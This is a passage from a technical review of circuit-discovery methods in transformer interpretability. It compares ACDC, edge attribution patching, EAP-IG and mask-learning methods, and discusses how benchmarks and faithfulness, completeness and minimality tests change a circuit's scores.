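In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) kept a set of heads fixed and changed only the replacements. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 letters, each B or C, and asked it to choose between the words "various" and "successful". Neither word was correct, but raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifted the model's preference. For each of four ways of ordering the letters, they selected up to 12 heads that accounted for much of this shift.

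They used two scores, removal and recovery. The removal score is the share of the shift that disappears when they ablate the heads. For the recovery score, they give the heads their outputs from prompts with the other count. The score is 1 if this reproduces the shift exactly, and lower if it falls short or overshoots. They searched for heads that scored at least 0.85 on removal and 0.70 on recovery, replacing the heads' outputs with zeros for removal and with averages for recovery.

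The researchers then tested the same heads under eight combinations of replacements, including zeros, averages, values from matched prompts, values from random prompts, and artificial values with realistic averages and correlations. One rule took all the heads' values from the same random prompt. Another drew a separate prompt for each head, which breaks the usual relationships between the heads' outputs. The table gives the lowest score for each set of heads.

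| Order of the letters | Lowest removal score | Lowest recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| All Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating, then the surplus letter | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Every score stayed well above zero, so the heads' influence doesn't depend on one particular replacement. But no set of heads reached 0.85 on removal under every replacement rule, and two sets fell below 0.70 on recovery. For the prompts with all Cs first, the replacement may not be the only reason for the shortfall. In a separate run at lower numerical precision, the heads chosen for that order scored only 0.66 on removal even when zeros were used as the replacement.

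The experiment changed the replacements only after the researchers had selected the heads, and it left the rest of the model running normally. In ACDC, the replacement was part of the search and affected every decision about what to keep, so the resulting circuits on IOI differed sixfold in size. A set of heads can therefore work reasonably well under several replacements even if a new search with one of them would have selected a different set.

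## How search methods build a circuit

The 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small can form 2³²⁴⁹¹ different circuits, which is too many to test. Some search methods score each part separately and keep the highest-scoring ones, some remove parts one at a time, and others train switches for all parts at once. These methods can return different circuits even when they use the same model, prompts and replacement values.

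### Scoring and masking components

Two early methods choose among components. Head importance scores (HISP), which Michel, Levy and Neubig introduced in 2019, rank attention heads with the help of gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the task score changes as each number in a vector changes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a score of this kind for each component *c*:

score of *c* = (corrupted output of *c* − clean output of *c*) · (gradient of the task score with respect to the output of *c*)

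The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If the task score responded linearly to every change, the result would be exactly the effect of patching *c*. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all components, so the method needs little compute. The researcher then keeps the *k* components with the largest scores.

Subnetwork probing (SP), which Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021, gives each component a mask value between 0 and 1. The original method checked whether a simple classifier could still read linguistic information from what was left of the model. Conmy and colleagues dropped the classifier and used the masks to mix clean and corrupted values. A component with a mask of 0.3, for example, passes on 30% of its clean output and 70% of its corrupted one. Training keeps the model's output close to normal, with a penalty that favours small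 circuits. Rounding the masks at the end turns each component fully on or off. Each penalty strength needs its own training run.

Conmy and colleagues also ran the methods on networks whose weights they had reset. HISP and SP could still find subgraphs that scored well in these networks when zeros replaced the removed parts. SP could also do this to some extent when corrupted values replaced them. The researchers took this as a sign that both methods are somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist. Most newer methods apply the same two ideas, gradients and masks, to connections.

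### ACDC: removing one connection at a time

ACDC automates the backward search that Wang and colleagues carried out by hand:

1. Start with every connection in place, and list the components from the output back to the input.
2. At the first component on the list, cut one incoming connection by sending the corrupted value over it.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of the current circuit. If cutting the connection raised it by less than a threshold τ, leave the connection cut. Otherwise restore it.
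4. Repeat this for the component's other incoming connections, then move on to the next component.

ACDC works backwards from the model's output, which keeps it from retaining components that can no longer affect that output. Once it has cut all of a component's outgoing connections, it cuts the incoming ones too.

The threshold τ limits how much each cut can increase the KL divergence, but not the total increase. Makou and colleagues used τ = 0.00063 on Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters. The search cut about 78,500 of the 80,581 connections and ended with a KL divergence of 0.50, nearly 800 times the threshold. τ has no obvious correct value, so they tried 11 and chose one that gave a reasonable trade-off between circuit size and divergence.

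ACDC is slow because it runs the model separately for each connection. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models, including 289 hours to choose thresholds.

On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept just 68 connections. All of them belonged to the circuit researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. On IOI, ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference as its metric, because these heads lower the score the search was meant to preserve. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

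### Why the order of removal matters

Suppose component A gets equal shares of its information from ten earlier components, and only A is connected to the output. Suppose also that the KL divergence equals the square of the missing share. Real KL divergence behaves roughly like this for small changes, because it is at its minimum when nothing is missing.

With τ = 0.04, ACDC first tests the connection from A to the output. Cutting it would raise the divergence from 0 to 1, so ACDC keeps it. Cutting the first of A's ten inputs raises the divergence from 0 to 0.01, and cutting the second raises it to 0.04, an increase of 0.03. ACDC removes both. Cutting a third would raise the divergence to 0.09, an increase of 0.05, so ACDC keeps that input and, for the same reason, the other seven. The circuit therefore includes eight of the ten inputs, and the two removed inputs differ from the rest only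 because ACDC tested them first.

Redundant components make the problem worse. If either of two inputs is enough on its own, ACDC cuts whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Testing them in the reverse order gives a circuit that contains the other input instead and has the same score.

Conmy and colleagues tested later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. They saw the order affect their results in one case. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), which adapted their code, reports that the order significantly affects how well ACDC identifies circuits. If a connection is missing from an ACDC circuit, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

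### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of cutting every connection without cutting any of them. The score for the connection from *u* to *v* is

score of *u* → *v* = (corrupted output of *u* − clean output of *u*) · (gradient of the task score with respect to the input of *v*)

The first factor is the change that patching would make to the input of *v*, and the second is how quickly the task score responds to that change. Their product is a first-order Taylor approximation of patching's effect on the score, which assumes that the score keeps changing at the rate measured at the clean run.

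The method is fast because a component's input is a sum, so all the connections into *v* share the same gradient. One backward pass gives the second factor for every connection in the model, and two forward passes, one clean and one corrupted, give the first. These three passes replace tens of thousands of runs. The researcher ranks the connections by the absolute size of their scores, averaged over many prompts, and keeps the top *k*.

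Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared these estimates with real patching on the docstring task. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects, and the best-fitting line put the real effects at about half the estimated size. For one connection they examined, the score changed quickly near the clean value and then levelled off, so the linear estimate was too large.

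EAP still beat ACDC at recovering hand-found circuits on IOI and greater-than, and lost to it only on the docstring task. A ranking can be useful even if the individual scores are wrong, as long as the important connections come near the top. In 2023, ACDC beat HISP and SP on three of five tasks by a similar measure. Later work has largely stopped comparing methods by their overlap with hand-found circuits, because it is a poor measure of success.

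### Averaging the gradient: EAP-IG

EAP can miss an important connection. Suppose a component outputs its input up to a maximum of 1, and its only incoming connection carries 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Cutting the connection changes the output from 1 to 0. But small changes to an input of 3 don't change the output, so the gradient and the EAP score are both 0.

The same problem rules out KL divergence as the measure for EAP. The divergence is at its minimum in the clean run, so its gradient is zero for every connection.

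Hanna and colleagues dealt with this by combining EAP with integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring inputs. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over *m* blends of the two prompts:

score of *u* → *v* = (corrupted output of *u* − clean output of *u*) · (1/*m*) Σₖ (gradient with respect to the input of *v* at blend *k*)

At blend *k*, the model's starting vectors are *k*/*m* of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. In the example, with *m* = 5, the component's inputs would be 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first input and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. More steps would bring the score closer to the true effect of −1.

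With *m* steps, EAP-IG takes up to *m* times as long as EAP, and Hanna and colleagues found five steps enough. A related version blends the outputs of components instead of the starting vectors, and the computation it needs also grows with the number of layers. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP and EAP-IG both need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one, which limits the tasks they suit.

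Hanna and colleagues then compared faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all of them. The gap was largest on tasks such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems". With 2,000 connections, the EAP circuit for that task was only halfway to full faithfulness, while the circuit from EAP-IG with KL divergence had reached it. On IOI, both methods stalled at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, whereas circuits based on real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

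### Why a ranking can return disconnected pieces

In the example with ten inputs, cutting any one of A's inputs in the otherwise intact model raises the divergence by only 0.01, while cutting the connection from A to the output raises it by 1. A method that scores each connection by this increase and keeps those above 0.04 would keep only the connection from A to the output. A would then receive only corrupted values and pass nothing useful to the output, so the circuit would fail. These scores are exact, so better gradients wouldn't help. ACDC keeps eight inputs because it measures each cut with the earlier cuts in place.

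Hanna and colleagues saw this on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". EAP selected many heads that had no incoming connections. After the researchers removed these dead ends, nothing remained of the circuits with 100 and 200 connections, and the one with 1,000 shrank to 807. EAP had also underrated the connection from the model's input to the first MLP layer, which the other methods scored highly.

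A partial remedy is to start at the output and repeatedly add the highest-scoring connection that leads into a component already in the circuit. Every connection then has a route to the output, but not necessarily one from the input. EAP's circuits for subject–verb agreement were still disconnected under this procedure.

### Learning all the connections together

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the mask idea to connections. Each connection *e* has a mask value *m*ₑ, and the input of a component is

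Σ (*m*ₑ × current output of the sender + (1 − *m*ₑ) × replacement value)

Training adjusts all the masks together to keep the output close to the full model's while leaving few connections on. The replacement values come from corrupted prompts or averages. This method doesn't require removing connections in a particular order or scoring each one separately, but the result depends on other settings, including the learning rate, the starting masks and the weight given to sparsity. The model also has to store each component's output separately rather than only their running sum.

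According to the review by Makou and colleagues, Edge Pruning found circuits in GPT-2 that were as faithful as those found by ACDC or EAP but had less than half as many connections. Its developers also ran it on a model with 13 billion parameters, about 100 times the size of the models that automated methods usually handle.

DiscoGP, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains masks too, but sets every removed connection to zero, so the sheaf it returns has to do the task by itself. As Chen, Jin and colleagues describe it, the method learns a number *l*ₑ for each connection and computes

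switch value = σ((*l*ₑ + random noise) / *T*)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a small *T* pushes the result towards one end or the other. The model runs with the switch rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of the unrounded value instead. The quantity to minimise is

fidelity loss + λₛ × average of σ(*l*ₑ) + λ_c × completeness loss

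The first term rewards doing the task, the second penalises size, and the third discourages leaving a working mechanism outside the sheaf. DiscoGP can also remove individual weights inside components, so its results are not always comparable with a list of connections.

### A common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested many of these methods on the same tasks in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The tasks were IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions (ARC), and the four models ranged from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. For each method, they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plotted faithfulness against size.

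Two metrics summarise each curve. The circuit–model distance is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that do the task well, including those that outperform the full model. The table gives some of the distances.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | IOI, Llama-3.1 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | ARC (easy), Llama-3.1 |
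|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Learned masks on connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – |
| EAP formula on components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG formula on components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

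EAP-IG did best on average. Real patching, which EAP-IG approximates, did much worse on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts for real patching because it is slow, but they also point out that the effects of single cuts may not predict the effect of many cuts together. Real patching also did poorly on a small model that they had trained to contain a known IOI circuit. On a scale where a perfect ranking of connections scores 1, it scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for connections scored at random, while the EAP-IG variants scored 0.71 and 0.81.

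Circuits made of components did much worse on distance, partly because the benchmark measures size by counting a component as all its outgoing connections. One whole head or MLP layer would exceed the limit for the smallest circuits, so the researchers selected single entries of each component's output vector and counted each entry as a fraction of the component's connections. This way of counting is reasonable, but it is of little help in judging which method best identifies the heads worth studying. On the performance ratio, the component version of EAP-IG even came first for multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, scoring 1.87 against 1.05 for the connection version.

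The tests also replaced removed parts with values from corrupted prompts. EAP's distance on IOI in GPT-2 small was 0.03 when its search used the same replacement and 0.29 when it used averages, so a method's score depends partly on how closely its search resembles the test.

### When ACDC beats EAP-IG

Those results don't include ACDC, but Makou and colleagues compared it with EAP-IG on a copying task. The model sees a string of random words, then ten other words, then the start of the first string again, and has to supply the word that followed in the original string. They ran ACDC, counted the connections it kept, and built EAP-IG circuits with the same number. They then enlarged the EAP-IG circuits until these recovered at least half of the full model's accuracy.

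| Pythia model | Connections ACDC kept | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy, equal size | EAP-IG accuracy, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 31% | 42% | 24% | 36% (1.5 times as many) |
| 160M | 12% | 92% | 15% | 49% (2 times) |
| 410M | 4% | 96% | 9% | 58% (3 times) |
| 1B | 9% | 93% | 6% | 58% (3 times) |
| 1.4B | 3% | 88% | 2% | 60% (5 times) |

In the four models with at least 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. Makou and colleagues attribute EAP-IG's low recovery to its ranking, which can pick connections that are individually important but don't form a working circuit.

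This doesn't contradict the benchmark, which never ranked EAP-IG against ACDC. The benchmark also gives very little weight to small circuits, the ones researchers most want to study. Half of the area comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the connections, and about 2% from circuits with less than 2%. A method whose circuits did nothing at any size up to 5%, but matched the model from 10% upwards, would get a distance of about 0.07, slightly better than EAP-IG's score on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5.

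The weighting can't explain the whole difference, though. If EAP-IG's circuits had done nothing at every size up to 2% on IOI, its distance would have been at least 0.03. It was 0.02 in Qwen-2.5 and 0.01 in Llama-3.1, so its small circuits evidently worked to some extent. Some of the difference may come from how the two studies scored success. The benchmark compares the logits of two candidate answers, whereas the copying test requires the right word to rank above every other token in a vocabulary of about 50,000. A damaged circuit could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

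The comparison also favors ACDC in one respect, because Makou and colleagues chose thresholds at which ACDC's circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, and so tested EAP-IG at sizes where they knew ACDC worked. Even so, the gap is large, since EAP-IG needed up to five times as many connections and still reached only 60% accuracy. Nobody has yet separated the effects of the task, the score and the model by running both methods on the benchmark at small sizes.

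### Combining methods

Syed and colleagues suggested using EAP to discard most connections with little compute, then running ACDC on the rest. On the docstring task, this recovered the hand-found circuit better than EAP alone. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports similar combinations in more recent entries to the benchmark. One team used EAP-IG's scores as the starting masks for Edge Pruning. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this raised the performance ratio from 1.85 to 2.37 but left the distance at 0.03. Averaging those scores with the scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG raised the ratio to 2.43.

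Another team kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how it selected connections. The team recomputed the scores on repeated samples of the prompts and dropped connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others. It also controlled the share of helpful connections and treated selection as a single optimisation problem. This gave some of the lowest distances on the benchmark, including 0.01 for IOI in Qwen-2.5. However, on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for ordinary EAP-IG.

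## How test results change with the definition

A circuit's score depends on the test method as well as on which parts the search selected. Ablating components and cutting connections can give very different scores for the same circuit. In the two main comparisons, the scores differed in opposite directions.

### Re-testing the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues got the IOI circuit's original score of 87% by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages. They treated each token position separately, so the circuit could include a head at the second "John" but not at the final "to".

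Miller and colleagues repeated the test with three changes:

- **Connections instead of heads.** Cutting every connection outside the circuit gave much higher scores than ablating heads. At the circuit's own token positions, the median was well over 100%.
- **Single values instead of averages.** Values from individual three-name prompts gave lower scores than averages did. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for connections.
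- **All positions.** Ablating at every token position, instead of only those the circuit specifies, consistently lowered the score.

A median well over 100% is a poor result because the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does. It is also the most relevant result for the published diagram, which specifies both connections and positions. Miller and colleagues think such a score would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

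Smaller details of the original test also affect the score. It rises steadily with the number of prompts averaged, and Wang and colleagues used only about seven per template. It is consistently higher for BABA prompts, where the repeated name comes first, than for ABBA prompts, and the overall score combines the two.

The order of averaging makes a further difference. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Miller and colleagues also divided first, prompt by prompt, and then averaged the percentages. An invented case with two prompts shows why the results differ:

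| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%, but averaging the percentages gives 137.5%. Averaging the percentages also gave much higher scores on the real circuit. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference on them was close to zero, and a few such scores can change the average a lot.

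Under either method, the circuit's scores vary widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's scores should vary little, since very high scores may otherwise offset very low ones in the average. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

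### Two more circuits

The docstring circuit completes documentation for Python functions. The researchers who found it tested it by resampling whole heads at all positions and counting how often the right word had the highest score. According to Miller and colleagues, these researchers might have trusted the circuit much less if they had cut connections using resampling, and more if they had cut connections using averages. Limiting the circuit to the token positions in its specification also lowered the scores a lot, which suggests that its heads matter at other positions too.

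Miller and colleagues also tested the Sports Players circuit, which names a player's sport in Pythia-2.8B, by replacing the values on connections outside it at specific positions. Accuracy was again 0% when the replacement values came from prompts about players of other sports, and far higher when they were averages. This doesn't refute the researchers who found the circuit, because they wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, not everything it needs to produce the answer.

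Miller and colleagues also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices. A circuit that scores 95% in one paper is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 87% in another.

### Keeping all of a component's connections

In the Pythia models, Makou and colleagues found that cutting connections gave lower scores. They had run ACDC on a copying task under five conditions, which differed in how common the words were, and took the connections that ACDC kept in all five as a shared core. They then tested this core in two ways:

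- **Edge-level test.** Only the core's own connections carry clean values.
- **Source-level test.** If a component sends at least one core connection, all its outgoing connections carry clean values.

If the senders recompute their outputs during the test, the source-level test is equivalent to a node-level test of the set of senders. The source-level test may also keep connections from a sender to components outside the set, but these don't affect the result because those components send only corrupted values onward.

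Across the five models, the core's accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62 in the edge-level test and 0.51 to 0.99 in the source-level test. The gap grew from 0.22 in the model with 70 million parameters to 0.85 in the one with 1.4 billion, where accuracy was about 0.12 in the edge-level test and about 0.97 in the source-level test. That model's core has about 27% of a typical circuit's connections and less than 1% of the model's. But across the five models, the core's connections involve 48–91% of the circuit's components, so keeping all of those components' outgoing connections restores much of what the core leaves out.

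These figures are for the shared core, which is a deliberately incomplete circuit. ACDC's full circuits do much better in the edge-level test. Their accuracy averaged 0.88 in the largest model, so a source-level test could add at most 0.12 there. A source-level test is most likely to mislead for small sets of connections spread over many components, because it can make such a set look nearly faithful when it can't do the task.

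### Why the scores moved in opposite directions

A node-level test keeps all connections between the circuit's components, while an edge-level test cuts the ones the circuit doesn't list. If both tests use the same replacement values, the difference between their scores is the combined effect of the unlisted connections.

In the earlier example, A outputs *a* = input, B outputs *b* = 2 × input − *a*, and the model outputs *a* + *b*. As before, the clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0. Suppose a circuit includes both components but leaves out the connection from A to B. This connection works against the answer because B subtracts *a*. If B's output is changed to *b* = input + *a*, the same connection helps.

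| | *b* = 2 × input − *a* | *b* = input + *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Clean output | 2 | 3 |
| Output with A and B kept | 2 | 3 |
| Output with A → B cut | 3 | 2 |
| Node-level score | 100% | 100% |
| Edge-level score | 150% | 67% |

Neither paper offers this explanation, but it follows from the definitions and fits both results. It implies that the connections missing from the IOI diagram lower the logit difference on balance. The connections responsible may include those from the name movers to the negative name movers, because the negative name movers act less strongly against the right name when the name movers are gone. Miller and colleagues didn't test which connections were responsible, so this is a guess.

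In the Pythia models, the connections outside the core probably help produce the output. ACDC kept many of them in at least one condition because cutting them moved the output away from the full model's.

The choice of score also limits what each study could find. A circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's, which can reveal that a connection left out of the circuit was harmful. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and the four larger Pythia models already get at least 93% of the copying prompts right. Cutting a harmful connection could therefore raise their accuracy by at most 7 percentage points, even if it made the right word much more likely.

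The docstring results suggest that cutting connections could make the same circuit look worse or better than in the original test, depending on the replacement values. So although an edge-level test is more specific than a node-level test, it isn't always stricter.

### Completeness and necessity

Because a circuit can be faithful without including the model's backups, Wang and colleagues also defined completeness, which requires the circuit *C* and the full model *M* to stay similar as parts are removed. For every subset *K* of the circuit, this quantity should be small:

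incompleteness = |F(*C* without *K*) − F(*M* without *K*)|

F is the average logit difference. Suppose two identical chains of components feed an OR gate, and *C* contains only one of them. If *K* is that whole chain, removing *K* makes the circuit fail the task, but the model can still do it using the other chain, so the incompleteness is large.

The IOI circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues removed random subsets and whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model, and found only small gaps between their logit differences. Then they built subsets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. They also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads without the backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was 0.1 away from the model's, compared with 0.46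 for the full circuit, but removing random subsets or whole classes showed that it was much less complete.

More recent papers often use "completeness" differently. Chen and colleagues, for example, use it for how much the model's performance changes when they ablate the circuit itself and leave the rest intact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a similar measure on a scale where a perfect circuit scores 0, because ablating it does as much damage as ablating the whole model. Makou and colleagues call this kind of test "necessity", a clearer name.

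Chen and colleagues worked out which connections the smallest circuit needs in order to pass each test, assuming that the gates feed the output directly:

| Gate | Inputs needed for faithfulness | Inputs needed for necessity |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All | Any one |
| OR | Any one | All |
| ADDER | All | All |

Passing the necessity test is little evidence that a circuit is faithful, and the reverse is also true. A circuit that includes only one input of an AND gate passes the necessity test even though it can't do the task. A circuit that includes only one input of an OR gate is faithful but not necessary.

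Necessity can also depend on whether the experimenter removes components or connections. Suppose a circuit is the chain input → A → B → C → output, but the model also has connections outside the circuit from the input to B and from B to the output, and the path input → B → output can do the task alone. Ablating A, B and C stops the model from doing the task, so the components are jointly necessary. Cutting only the chain's connections leaves input → B → output working, so the circuit's connections are not necessary.

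The full Pythia circuits do well on this more specific test. Cutting all of a circuit's connections reduced accuracy to 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to at most one right answer in 225 for the other six. But this doesn't show that every connection in a circuit matters, because cutting one vital connection could have the same effect.

Wang and colleagues' version of completeness also changes when *K* is a set of connections. Removing a head from the full model blocks all of its output, but removing only the head's connections that are in the circuit leaves its other connections working. The full model may then keep abilities that the circuit lacks, even if the model has no backup heads. There are also far more subsets to check. The version of the IOI circuit with 1,041 connections has 2¹⁰⁴¹ of them.

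### Minimality

A minimal circuit has no unnecessary parts. Because of backups, removing one part and checking the score isn't enough to test this. Wang and colleagues therefore count a head *v* as necessary if there is some other set of heads *K* for which this quantity is large:

minimality score = |F(*C* without *K* and *v*) − F(*C* without *K*)|

They found such a set for every head in the IOI circuit, though for some heads the score was only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

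The blog post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, by Niels and Iván, shows that under these definitions, a circuit and a smaller part of it can both be faithful, complete and minimal. In their example, the model's output is the sum of three components. Component A does the task alone, and the other two always output −1 and +1. Setting either constant component to zero ruins the output, so the circuit with all three components meets the definitions. Setting both to zero leaves the output unchanged, so A alone also meets them.

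Whether a circuit is minimal can depend on the choice of graph. If one node represents both constant components, it always outputs 0 and the circuit doesn't need it, so the larger circuit isn't minimal. If each component has its own node, the larger circuit is minimal, although the computation is the same. Niels and Iván warn that moving from components to connections can have the same effect, because it also divides the model into smaller parts.

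A circuit can be minimal as a set of components but not as a set of connections. If components A and B both matter but A's output doesn't affect B, then {A, B} is minimal. The set of all connections between A, B, the input and the output isn't minimal, because it includes the unneeded connection A → B.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several grades of minimality. A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one part whose removal breaks faithfulness. In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single part breaks faithfulness. The strongest grade, cardinal minimality, requires that no faithful circuit has fewer parts. The three-component circuit in the blog post is locally minimal but not cardinally minimal, because A alone would be faithful.

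Proving the strongest grade by brute force means testing every subset of a circuit's connections, which is possible only for very small circuits, since even 13 connections have 8,192 subsets. *Circuit Condensation* obtains circuits of about this size by training a small add-on to the model so that the behaviour uses fewer connections. Of the 19 circuits small enough for the full test, 11 were exactly minimal and the other 8 had removable connections. Cutting connections in pairs also revealed dependencies that cutting them one at a time missed. These results apply to the retrained models; for circuits of matched accuracy in the original models, testing every subset was infeasible in all 19 cases.

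### Statistical tests of six circuits

How large a score has to be before it counts as evidence is a separate problem. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues treat a circuit as a set of connections and propose three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts. It fails if the data show that the true share lies outside the range from 40% to 60%.
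- **Independence.** Once the circuit's connections are cut, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score on that prompt.
- **Minimality.** Cutting any connection in the circuit should matter more than cutting an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant connections, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, cut one of its new connections, and repeat this at least 1,000 times. The circuit fails if one of its own connections clearly doesn't exceed 90% of these effects.

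They applied the tests to two circuits in compiled models, whose workings are known, and four that researchers had found by hand.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "x" (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
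| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A failed test is more informative than a pass, because each test starts by assuming that the circuit is ideal, and a flawed circuit can pass if there isn't enough data to expose the flaw. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a flaw. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit outscores the model, but not by how much, so a circuit that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass.

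Shi and colleagues' minimality result for the IOI circuit seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found a use for every head. Both findings can be true, because every head can matter even if some of the connections between heads don't. Wang and colleagues' test also allowed them to remove other heads first to reveal a head that acts as a backup, while Shi and colleagues cut each connection with the rest of the circuit in place. Starting with the least important connections, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit and 50% of the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

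Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with 100 random ones made of complete paths from input to output. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random ones containing 30%. All four are therefore much better than chance, even though none is ideal.

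Makou and colleagues later made a similar comparison for the Pythia circuits, and all 75 beat 100 random sets of connections of the same size. This test was probably easier to pass because the random connections didn't have to form paths.

Necessity was harder to compare with chance. For all four hand-found circuits, cutting the circuit did more damage than cutting equally many connections outside it. But when the cut connections' values were replaced with values from corrupted prompts, cutting the IOI or greater-than circuit alone did more damage than cutting every connection in the model. This didn't happen when the values were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality, especially when the replacement values come from corrupted prompts.

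### Should the test match the claim?

Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit as its discoverers defined it. If the definition specifies connections, the test should cut connections, and if it specifies token positions, the test should distinguish those positions. The rule is well justified because a test that ablates only heads gives the same score to any two circuits with the same heads, even if one has the wrong connections.

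A researcher who claims only that certain heads are sufficient should be allowed to keep every connection between them in the test. Similarly, a study that compares only lists of heads across conditions can test heads rather than edges. Makou and colleagues say that any study comparing circuits across conditions must use edge-level tests, but this is right only for studies that compare connections, as theirs does.

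An edge-level test also checks a stronger claim than some diagrams are meant to make. An arrow may mean only that one component affects another, without implying that the missing arrows are unimportant. Patching that one connection is enough to test this. If the whole diagram scores badly on an edge-level test, the listed connections don't reproduce the model's behaviour by themselves, but each of them could still matter.

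Researchers still have several choices to make after matching the test to the claim. On the docstring task, two tests that both cut connections gave very different scores because one replaced the cut connections' values with averages and the other with values from single prompts. Researchers therefore need to report which replacement they use, along with the score and how they average it.

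## Smaller units: neurons, learned features and token positions

Most of the circuits described so far consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers. A circuit that includes an MLP layer includes thousands of neurons, even if the model uses only a few of them for the task.

A neuron is one of the numbers in the middle of an MLP layer, between its two matrices. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out, each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream:

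MLP output = Σₙ (activation of neuron *n*) × *w*ₙ

An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions (plus a constant in some models), so the layer splits into neurons just as an attention layer splits into heads. Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, has 234 heads and MLP layers combined, but 239,616 neurons.

### Consistent components, specific neurons

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits of components with circuits of neurons on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colours, and easy and hard science questions. It used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

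For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers scored every unit and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit was the set of units that made the cut on at least half of the prompts. They then measured two properties:

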